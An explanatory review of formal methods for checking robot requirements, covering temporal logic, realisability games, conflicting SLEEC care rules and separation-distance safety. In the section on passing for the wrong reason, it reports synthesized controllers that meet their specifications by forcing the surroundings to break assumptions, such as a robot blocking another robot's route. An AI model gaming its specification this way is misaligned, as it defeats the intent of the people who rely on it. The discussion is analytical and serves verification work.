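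The computer joins the requirements' formulas with "and" and translates the result into a machine. It then searches the machine for a lasso, which is a path from the start to a loop that contains an accepting state. Following the path once and then repeating the loop forever gives a run that fulfils every requirement. If there is no lasso, the requirements contradict one another. For example, if someone adds "the gripper always stays closed" and "the worker is eventually ready" to the requirement above, the machine enters the state "release owed" once the worker is ready. No permitted step leads back, so no lasso exists. *ARSENAL* (2014), a system that turns English requirements into formulas, checks its output in this way. Some checkers also explain a failure, such as the one in *LTLGuard* (2026), which returns either an example run or a smaller set of formulas that is already contradictory.

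The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* notes that it is usually much smaller in practice. Translation can still be the slowest step, as it was for larger sets of requirements in *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (2015) until the researchers switched to a better translator.

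Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed to check it grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but the running time may grow exponentially. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) points out that satisfiability is the special case of realisability in which the surroundings control nothing. A satisfiability test therefore assumes that the robot can control the worker's actions as well as its own.

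### Playing against the surroundings

A realisability test models the worker as the robot's opponent in an endless game. In each round, the opponent sets the worker's signals and the robot then sets its own outputs. The robot wins if the resulting run fulfils the specification. The requirements are realisable if the robot has a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does. The opponent stands for everything a worker might do, including by accident, so the model doesn't imply that the worker is hostile.

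When the requirements only restrict individual steps, the computer can solve the game by elimination. It starts with every position and deletes those from which the opponent can force a violation in the next step. Then it deletes those from which the opponent can force the game into a deleted position, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. The requirements are realisable if the robot can always begin in one of the remaining positions.

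In the handover without a signal, a position only needs to record whether the robot has just released. If it has, the opponent does not pull, and if it hasn't, the opponent pulls. The computer deletes both positions and the robot loses. With the signal and the two-way assumption, there are four positions:

| Worker has just said "ready" | Robot has just released | What the worker must do next | Requirement |
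|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pull | kept |
| yes | no | pull | broken |
| no | yes | not pull | broken |
| no | no | not pull | kept |

The computer deletes the middle two rows. From the top or bottom row, the robot can always copy what the opponent does with the signal and remain in one of those two rows. The computer therefore keeps both, and the robot wins by copying the signal.

Full LTL takes much more computation. As Chatterjee and colleagues describe, the computer first builds a Büchi automaton. This machine may have several possible next states and accepts a run if any series of choices works out, which amounts to guessing the future. A robot can't do that, so the computer converts the machine into one whose state depends only on what has already happened. It then splits each state into a move by the surroundings and a move by the robot. Building the machine and converting it can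 each cause exponential growth, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst-case time is doubly exponential. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when *n* is 3 and about 4.3 billion when *n* is 5.

Engineers avoid most of this computation by restricting what they write. The most popular restriction is a fragment of LTL called Generalised Reactivity(1), or GR(1). A GR(1) specification describes the surroundings and the robot using three kinds of statement: what is true at the start, which steps are allowed, and what must happen again and again forever. The robot must satisfy the statements about it as long as the statements about the surroundings hold. "If the worker is ready, the robot eventually releases" does not have this form, but an engineer can express it by adding a variable, *owed*, that behaves like the two-state machine described earlier, and requiring that *owed*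 be false again and again.

GR(1) is cheaper because the rules about allowed steps already describe the board on which the game takes place, so the computer does not have to build and convert an automaton. It solves the game with three nested loops:

- The outer loop keeps the positions from which the robot can go on reaching all its goals.
- The middle loop works backwards from a goal and adds positions from which the robot can get closer to it.
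- The inner loop lets the robot wait for as long as the surroundings fail to do something that the assumptions say they do repeatedly.

*A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the worst-case time as proportional to *n* × *m* × *N*², where *n* is the number of recurring assumptions, *m* is the number of recurring goals, and *N* is the number of possible combinations of values for all the variables. Ten true-or-false variables have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have about a million. The time therefore still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) explains that it is no longer doubly exponential.

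The number of variables is only a rough guide to the actual effort. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated controllers for several robot tasks and found that a specification with fewer variables did not reliably need less memory. Their software stores sets of positions in compressed form, and how well these sets compress depends on how the constraints interact.

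### Finding the requirements that conflict

If a tool reports only that a hundred requirements are unrealisable, the engineer still doesn't know which ones conflict. Tools therefore extract a minimal conflicting subset, or unrealisable core, which is unrealisable by itself but becomes realisable if the engineer removes any one requirement.

The simplest method removes each requirement in turn and repeats the realisability test on the rest. If they are still unrealisable, it leaves that requirement out, and otherwise it puts it back. One pass is enough because adding a requirement can never make an unrealisable set realisable. This takes 117 tests for 117 requirements, however, and many tools therefore use delta debugging, which tries to discard large blocks of requirements at once.

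Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, illustrate this with a lift that serves three floors. Three of its requirements form a core:

- The lift starts on floor 1.
- It does not move up when there are no requests.
- It visits floor 2 again and again.

If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave floor 1. The full specification contains six cores, and only the rule against moving up without a request appears in all of them, so it is the only requirement the engineer could change by itself to resolve every conflict. Dropping the visits to floor 2 would leave other conflicts, including the same one over floor 3. Maoz and Shalom tested published specifications and found that most had more than one core, so if a tool reports only one, the engineer may have to discover the others in later rounds.

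Some tools can also produce a counter-strategy, a way for the surroundings to force a violation. *Spectra* (2019) describes a tool that lets the engineer play through the counter-strategy. For the handover without a signal, the counter-strategy is for the person to pull if the robot has held on and not to pull if it has let go. This shows the engineer that the robot lacks advance notice of the pull. The engineer could then weaken the requirement, give the robot more information, or assume more about the person.

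Adding an assumption to repair a specification can be dangerous. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a system must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. If someone cancels in every step, the system cannot meet both requirements. The specification becomes realisable if the engineer assumes that nobody ever cancels, but a system generated under that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. If a patient used "cancel" to tell a robot to wait, this repair would remove the patient's protection. The specification also becomes realisable under the milder assumption that each request is eventually followed by a moment without a cancel signal, unless the system has already granted the request.

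Software can search for repairs too. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) presents AuRUS, which edits unrealisable formulas to make them realisable. The engineer still has to find out whether real people's behaviour will match an edited assumption.

### Conflicts among the dressing requirements

Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability check on their 117 requirements for the dressing robot, separately for each of six categories of teamwork concern. FRET groups requirements that share outputs and passes each group to a model checker called Kind 2.

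| Category | Requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 42 | Four groups unrealisable at the first moment, two timeouts, one crash |
| Communication and decision support | 35 | Conflicts over confirming a command, errors at the first moment |
| Team capabilities and authority | 20 | Three errors at the first moment, several timeouts |
| Control and coordination | 10 | Several errors at the first moment |
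| Information sharing and awareness | 9 | No problem found |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | No problem found |

Only 10 of the 117 requirements belong to categories in which the check found no problem. Some groups in the other categories may have passed, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not give a count. If the check times out or crashes, it remains unknown whether the requirements contradict each other.

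The clearest contradiction is about when the robot must confirm a command. One requirement is that it must confirm immediately whenever ambiguity or risk is present. Two others require it to use more than one channel, such as speech and gesture, before it confirms. One of these applies when a spoken command is incomplete, and the other when background noise is overpowering.

If someone mumbles half a command and its meaning is unclear, the robot must confirm at once, but it must also do something else before confirming. Under FRET's published formula for "before", the later event can't happen until the step after the earlier one, so doing both in the same step does not help. The three requirements are satisfiable, since a run in which everybody speaks clearly fulfils them all, but they are unrealisable because the robot can't stop people from mumbling. Assuming that nobody mumbles would remove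 the conflict, but many people who need help to dress do mumble.

Chakraborty and colleagues instead propose rewriting the first requirement so that, whenever ambiguity or risk is present, the robot must use more than one channel before confirming. They repeated the check after this change but do not report the outcome, and they say they can't establish whether the change resolved every conflict. As written, the three requirements no longer contradict one another, because they demand the same response to different triggers. However, a robot that never confirms anything would also satisfy all three, so the duty to confirm now needs its own deadline.

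Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the errors at the first moment instead to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state. For example, one requirement might make the robot report a fault immediately, while another forbids any report before the robot has identified the user. The robot can meet both later in a run if it identified the user early. But if the robot can start with a fault, it may have to report in the first step, before it has had time to identify anyone. Assuming that the robot starts without faults would remove the error, provided that something such as a self-test makes the assumption true.

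FRET's check also ignores probabilities. The requirements about incomplete commands and background noise only need to hold with a probability above 0.9, but the check treats them as if they must always hold. This is cautious for a minimum probability, because a robot that always complies also complies more than 90% of the time. It can produce false alarms when two requirements conflict only in rare cases that the probabilities would allow. The clash over confirmation is probably not a false alarm. If the 0.9 applies each time the trigger occurs, as in FRET's formula for detecting collisions, the robot cannot comply with both requirements when their triggers coincide.

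Checking one category at a time can miss conflicts between categories. *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Mavridou, Katis and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking parts separately gives the same answer as checking the whole if the parts share no outputs and the assumptions concern only inputs. FRET's groups are designed to share no outputs, but the six categories are based on teamwork concerns and may share some. Two requirements in different categories might then need opposite values of the same output, although each is realisable alone. Mavridou and colleagues warn that checking in parts is too optimistic in such cases. Three of the dressing requirements come from a single hazard and deal with confirming a command, validating it before carrying it out, and not carrying out an unsafe one. They fall into three different categories, so they were not checked together.

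Even a check of all 117 requirements at once could miss a conflict between requirements that use different names for related things. For example, the dressing robot must stop its audio feedback when the person speaks, and must immediately remind the person to keep still when a collision is possible. If the reminder is spoken and the person is talking as the arm comes close, the robot must be silent and speak at the same time. The published formulas use separate variables for stopping the audio and giving the reminder, so in the model the robot can do both. The check would find the conflict only if someone added a rule that a spoken reminder counts as audio.

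### Passing for the wrong reason

A requirement of the form "if ... then" holds if its trigger never occurs. If a wiring error keeps *ready* false forever, a robot that never releases anything satisfies G (*ready* → F *release*). Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) repeats an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to them, a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings. There is no comparable figure for robots that work with people.

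The standard remedy is to change the requirement so that it should fail, then repeat the check. Replacing *release* with "false" gives G (*ready* → F false), which holds only if the worker is never ready. If the model passes this version too, the original pass is no evidence that *release* follows *ready*. Such tests are now a routine step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to the requirements alone, before a model exists. This would reveal, for example, that "stop if tracking is lost" has no effect in a set that also includes "tracking is never lost".

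A robot can also meet its specification by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives an example about requests and grants that also applies to a robot handing parts to a worker. The assumption is that the worker keeps asking for parts forever, but never repeats a request before the robot has met the last one. The robot must meet each request in the next step. If the robot ignores the first request, the worker must either stop asking or repeat the request, and both contradict the assumption. The specification is then true, although the robot never hands over anything.

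Synthesis tools can generate strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a six-cell maze, where both must use the same narrow middle passage. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot kept visiting the other two. The tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits for the other to move up, then drives into one of the other's corners and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot no longer has to visit its own corners. If the other robot were a nurse on a ward, this controller would pass its check by blocking the nurse's way.

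Slugs already has a partial safeguard called strict realisability. The robot must obey its own safety rules as long as the safety rules for its surroundings have held, so it can't break a safety rule to obstruct a recurring assumption. However, parking in the maze breaks no safety rule, so strict realisability doesn't prevent it.

Before generating a controller, engineers can check whether the specification lets the robot succeed by making its surroundings break an assumption. Conner and colleagues describe a test that replaces all the robot's requirements with a single impossible goal. The robot can then win the game only by forcing the surroundings to break an assumption. If it can win from any reachable position, the specification allows such a strategy, and the software can list the assumptions responsible.

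Majumdar and colleagues change the synthesis algorithm so that it accepts only strategies under which the surroundings can still meet the recurring assumptions made about them, whatever has happened so far. The algorithm uses four nested loops where ordinary GR(1) synthesis uses three, but its worst-case time grows at the same rate. In the maze, each robot lets the other through, as intended. The algorithm ensures only that the assumptions can be met, and a person may still fail to meet them.

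A realisable specification can still produce a faulty strategy. Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing specifications for four kinds of task, including a river-crossing puzzle and quadcopter flights. With one way of writing the assumption about repeated attempts, some realisable specifications produced strategies that could enter a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. The team therefore added a program that searches each generated strategy for dead ends, such cycles, and breaches of the rules for starting actions and reporting their results. If the program confirms a fault, the software does not build the controller. Each search covers only one strategy, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they change a requirement and generate a new strategy.

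## What can be done when people's rules for a robot conflict?

Requirements sometimes contradict each other because they are carelessly worded, and sometimes because people want incompatible things. For example, a nurse may want a care robot to call for help whenever someone falls, while the person who lives with the robot may not want it to call anyone without permission. Better wording can't reconcile these wishes, and the people who hold them seldom write their requirements in temporal logic.

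*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022) proposed a method by which ethicists, lawyers, users and engineers turn broad principles into concrete rules for a robot. The results are known as SLEEC rules, because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Engineers have since built a formal language for them that stays close to English:

when *trigger* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception*

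A rule's trigger and response are events, such as a fall or a phone call. The exception is a condition the robot can check, and the rule may specify a different response when that condition holds.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group turns a principle into a rule. "Respect the user's autonomy" is too vague for a robot to follow, so the group chooses a proxy, something observable that stands in for the principle. One proxy for autonomy is whether the user assents to what the robot is about to do. The group then finds a capability that can detect assent, such as speech recognition, and writes the rule in terms of it.

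### Exceptions to exceptions

A rule can have several exceptions. In an example from a nursing home, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into three ordinary conditionals:

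- If the user asks and is dressed, open the curtains.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain.
- If the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

In this translation, a later exception matters only if all the earlier ones apply. That makes no difference to the curtains, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

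- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input on a screen.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

If a patient finishes every repetition and then feels unwell, the first exception does not apply, so the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. Calinescu and colleagues describe a different convention, in which the outermost exception that applies determines the response, so the robot would alert the nurse. Two teams could therefore use the same rule but build robots that treat the same patient differently.

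### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues take their main example from ALMI, a project that built a home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps its user cook a pasta dish and can call for help. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

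Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds *a* minutes later. The robot must not call before minute 4 has passed, but it must call between minute *a* and minute *a* + 2.

| Alarm sounds at minute | Robot must call between minutes | Can the robot obey both rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | No |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | No |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | No |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | Yes, by calling after minute 4 |
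| 5 | 5 and 7 | Yes |

The rules clash when the whole period for calling falls inside the ban. This happens when *a* + 2 ≤ 4, so any alarm in the first two minutes causes a clash. The timeline uses the four-minute ban in Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules. In their text, the ban lasts three minutes, which would limit the clash to alarms in the first minute.

They suggest cutting the ban to one minute. A clash would then require *a* + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible if the alarm sounds after the fall. Even if both happen at once, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still have a minute left to call.

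This repair doesn't cover an alarm that sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds, the person falls 90 seconds later and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. It must call within the next 30 seconds, but it is also banned from calling for the next 60. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this conflict. The repair also fails if the robot reports the fall again every minute while the person is on the floor, because each report starts a new ban on calling.

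Shortening the ban also reduces protection when there is no fire. Someone who falls and refuses help can now count on only one minute without a call. An exception for smoke alarms would have kept the four minutes in every other case. When Calinescu and colleagues describe the robot in operation, they do let a smoke alarm override the ban, which deals with the conflict more directly.

The rule about falls has a second fault. It forbids a call whenever the person does not assent, and an unconscious person can't assent. The revised rule counts a refusal only if the person is responsive:

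- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call within 1 minute.

The robot now needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to detect a response. If it wrongly classes a deaf person as unresponsive, it may make an unwanted call. If it mistakes an unconscious person's groan for a response, it no longer has a duty to call.

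### Conflict, redundancy, insufficiency and over-restrictiveness

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines the faults a set of SLEEC rules can have. Let *B* be the set of all sequences of events that obey every rule.

- A rule is *redundant* if removing it adds nothing to *B*. Suppose the robot must signal as soon as someone asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A rule that it open them within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant.
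- A rule is in *conflict* with others if triggering it makes a violation inevitable. The conflict is "vacuous" if this happens every time, and "situational" if it happens only in some circumstances, as with the smoke alarm.
- The rules are *insufficient* if *B* contains a sequence in which something happens that people wanted to prevent.
- The rules are *over-restrictive* if *B* contains no sequence in which the robot achieves one of its purposes. ALMI's original rules were over-restrictive because they left no way to call for an unconscious person.

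ALMI's revised rules still have a gap, because under Feng and colleagues' definitions an exception depends on the person's state at the moment the rule is triggered. If someone falls, refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, no rule requires the robot to call for help unless it reports the fall again.

### Two ways of checking the rules

One method compares rules in pairs. It translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for systems that perform events in sequence. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker then runs the two rules together. In the smoke-alarm example, they reach a point where the deadline forbids another tock before the call and the ban forbids the call, so nothing can happen next and the checker reports a deadlock. The method finds conflicts and redundancies, and engineers can use it to compare a robot's design with the rules.

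The other method, which Feng and colleagues built into a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules at once. It turns each rule into a logical statement about timed events, such as "for every request there is an opening no more than 30 minutes later". The tool can then find most of the faults by testing satisfiability, which means checking whether a set of statements can all be true together. To test whether a rule is redundant, it checks whether the robot could break that rule while obeying all the others. If not, the rule is redundant. To test for insufficiency, it looks for a sequence of events in which the unwanted event happens even though the robot obeys every rule.

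Only the second method would find the redundant curtain rule, because neither of the other two rules implies it on its own. But this method doesn't find every situational conflict. It looks for cases like the smoke alarm, where bans cover the whole period in which the robot must act. Feng and colleagues leave out conflicts that arise through a chain of rules, so the rules may still conflict even if the method finds nothing. The tool can test for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness only if someone has listed the unwanted events and the robot's purposes.

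Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given duty is coNP-complete, even when the rules have no time limits, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, LEGOS-SLEEC took less than a minute on a laptop for each set of rules that Feng and colleagues tried.

### A trial with 233 rules

Feng and colleagues ran the first large trial of such checks. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a dressing robot, an industrial robot arm, a drone that treats tree diseases, and ALMI. Each system had between 15 and 39 rules. The dressing robot's 31 rules had 39 exceptions.

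The abstract reports 62 issues, but the results by type add up to 68: 38 cases of insufficiency, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness. A later paper on the tool gives 40 for the same number of rules. The rule writers dismissed six further warnings as spurious. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the writers had already reviewed the rules by hand.

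The remaining issues had therefore survived a careful human review. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the robot could measure, so a reader could easily miss it. Every system had at least one insufficiency. The writers sometimes debated whether the event in question, such as a patient disconnecting a health sensor, was really unwanted.

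They usually dealt with an issue by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%), and they set one issue aside as too complex. They found the tool's explanations helpful but wanted it to suggest repairs. They also said using the tool from the start would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review.

The rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the tool's developers. The trial had no comparison group, and nobody planted known faults to see how many the tool would miss. The trial is good evidence that such a tool finds problems that experts overlook, but it doesn't show how many problems remain.

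Later work has focused on making the results easier to use. Early users complained that LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every condition at every moment. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) cut the list to the relevant values. All four people who tried both versions worked faster with the new one, but they used the two versions on different problems, and the new one also added auto-completion.

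*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain the pairwise checker's output and propose repairs. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics each had 25 minutes to fix four planted faults. Both groups fixed all four with the language model, and two of four without it on a different set of rules. Success meant a set of rules without contradictions. A group can achieve that by deleting the rule that protects the user, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the repairs.

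### Which value should give way?

A checker can show that a rule about respecting a refusal of help conflicts with a rule about responding to a fire alarm, but logic can't determine which should take priority. People have to decide, and the result depends on who takes part.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, describe how people resolved a conflict between rules for a network of sensors that monitors a patient's health. If the patient switched from full to partial consent during outdoor tracking, one rule required the system to stop and another required it to continue. Two requirements engineers discussed the conflict with the system's own engineer, who said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data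 and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule against outdoor tracking. The rules no longer conflict, but the system keeps tracking a patient who has withdrawn consent to be tracked, and no patient took part in the discussion.

Once people have decided how to resolve a conflict, they can write the decision as an exception to a rule. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a care robot whose user refuses medication. Missing a dose of insulin can do serious harm, while missing a vitamin tablet does little. Under one of their rules, the robot does not give non-critical medication that the user refuses, unless the user has refused a set number of times, in which case the robot reports this to a human supervisor. Townsend and colleagues stress that the people who write the rules make the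 moral choice and the robot carries it out. Exceptions suit conflicts that people can foresee and describe, but each conflict needs its own exception, and every new exception can create more conflicts.

Ranking the rules avoids having to write an exception for each conflicting pair. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach, developed for automated cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a "rulebook" gives every possible outcome a score of zero or more for how badly the outcome breaks that rule. For example, a speed rule may count the seconds spent above the limit. Some rules rank above others, but not every pair is ranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y*, *y* breaks a higher-ranked rule more badly than *x*.

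Suppose an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane, and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| D | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding a blocked path ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. The two rules in between, about the lane line and the distance from the obstacle, are not ranked against each other. Under this ranking, path A is the worst, and C is better than D because it is shorter. B and C can't be compared, because each breaks a middle rule that the other keeps. The designers can leave the choice to the car's software or settle it by ranking the two middle rules. The car squeezes past on path B if the lane line ranks higher, and crosses the line on path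 C if distance does.

A higher-ranked rule overrides every rule below it, even when breaking it would be a small violation. In another example, Censi and colleagues rank collisions that are the car's fault above collisions that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. The same ranking would make the car avoid a slight crash that was its own fault even if that led to a severe crash that was someone else's.

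Priorities can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for automated driving, gives the example that making progress may matter more for an ambulance on duty than keeping to the correct side of the road. Townsend and colleagues make a similar point about care. Respecting a person's wishes may matter more than preventing harm when the harm is trivial and the interference serious, even though preventing harm seems more important.

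For ALMI, ranking the fire rule above the ban would resolve the smoke-alarm clash without shortening the ban. It would not help the unconscious person when there is no fire, because the fault there is treating silence as a refusal.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic to resolve such dilemmas. In fuzzy logic, a condition such as "distressed" can be true to a degree. People would still have to decide how much distress justifies opening the curtains while someone is undressed.

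The robot could instead ask the person, as ALMI does after a fall. This is the best way to respect their wishes if there is time, they can answer and the decision mainly affects them. A fire may also endanger the neighbours, so the person's refusal shouldn't settle that case.

If there is no time to ask, the robot could try to predict the answer. In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) studied conflicts over sharing a person's location with 396 participants. They found that knowing a user's values helped a system predict which side the user would prefer. A wrong guess about a medical emergency could do far more harm than one about location sharing.

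### Can a list of rules ever be complete?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave the example of a driver who has one rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, when a fault makes both lights show. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause trouble later. He agreed that no set of rules could tell people what to do in every situation.

Turing was replying to the argument that people can't be machines because no such rules govern their lives. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a body works whether or not anyone knows them. This distinction defends the possibility of thinking machines, but it doesn't help people write SLEEC rules, because those are rules of conduct. Calinescu and colleagues cite Turing's point as an open problem and note that there is no agreed way to decide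 when a set of rules is sufficient.

One reply is that SLEEC rules only have to set limits on what a robot does, and its main program handles the rest. This leaves less for the rules to cover, but the limits can still be incomplete, as the rule about the unconscious person was.

People can also add exceptions as they discover the need for them. Townsend and colleagues accept that their method guarantees a way to add exceptions, but not that anyone has found them all. De Sanctis and colleagues have made this easier with software that checks a robot's actions against the rules while it operates and lets people add or remove rules. Someone still has to notice that an exception is missing, and may do so only after its absence has caused harm.

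Rulebooks seem to escape the objection only in part. They can score any outcome, including one that nobody foresaw, so the car can still compare stopping with going when both traffic lights show. But the scores reflect only the kinds of harm that the designers included, so blocking an ambulance adds nothing to the score if no rule covers it.

A robot can also have a general rule to call a person when no other rule fits, but this works only if the robot recognises that none does. ALMI's original rules did cover an unconscious person on the floor, and they prohibited the robot from calling.

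## How can the person be represented in a proof?

ALMI's rules about falls failed because their writers assumed the person could answer the robot. Any proof about a person and a robot includes a description of the person, and the proof covers only people who fit that description. Engineers can allow for anything a human body can do, assume that the person behaves in certain ways, estimate from recordings how people are likely to move, or describe the person's beliefs and intentions. A broader description covers more people, but engineers can then prove fewer of the robot's actions safe.

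### A person who may do anything

Engineers can use reachability analysis to work out where a person's body could be a moment later, without assuming anything about what the person wants. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) defines a system's *reachable set* as every state it can get into from its possible starting states, and its *reachable occupancy* as every point in space it can fill in those states. If a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, then after 0.3 seconds it is somewhere in a ball of radius 60 centimetres around its starting point. Doubling the time gives the ball eight times the volume, so a robot that stops quickly has much less space to keep clear of.

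Software generally can't compute the exact set, so it computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. The robot may then stop unnecessarily, but it won't continue when it should stop.

SARA shield, a safety program that Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, use and extend, applies this idea many times a second:

1. It takes the next short piece of the robot's planned movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop.
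2. It computes the space that the robot will fill during this combined movement, and the space that each part of the person's body could fill in the same time.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot carries out the next piece of its plan. If they do overlap, it continues with the last movement that passed the check, which ends in a stop.

The robot starts at rest and always has a checked way of stopping, so the guarantee carries over from each step to the next. The proof shows that a moving robot will not touch the person if the sensors locate the person correctly and no part of the person's body moves faster than assumed. The person can still walk into a robot that has stopped.

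### How far away must the robot stay?

Factories can use a simpler version of the same argument, called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must always be far enough from the person to stop before they meet. The rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated much of that specification. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of the protective separation distance, which add up as follows:

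*S* = *h*(*t* + *s*) + *rt* + *b* + *c* + *z*

Here *h* is the person's speed towards the robot and *r* is the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time *t* to react, and the robot then takes time *s* to stop, covering a braking distance *b*. The term *c* allows for how far a hand or arm could get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and *z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

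Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards someone who is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The system reacts in 0.15 seconds. The arm then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, so it takes 0.4 seconds to stop once it starts braking. The two allowances add up to 0.25 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 |
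| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Robot moves while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | | 0.25 |
| Total | | 1.48 |

The person's own movement accounts for about 60% of the total distance. Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance to 0.94 metres, because the robot also stops sooner. However slowly it moves, the robot must stop once the person is within 0.49 metres, so this method can't cover a worker taking a part from the gripper or a carer's robot guiding a person's arm into a sleeve. Robots that touch people need limits on how hard they can press or hit.

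The speed a proof assumes for the person is a convention. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* uses the figures in the standard ISO 13855, which are 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. At that speed, the separation distance has to include 18 centimetres for the person's movement while that robot reacts and stops, compared with 37 centimetres at 1.6 metres per second.

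The robot's stopping time also needs evidence. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, so engineers have to use the longest time they have measured.

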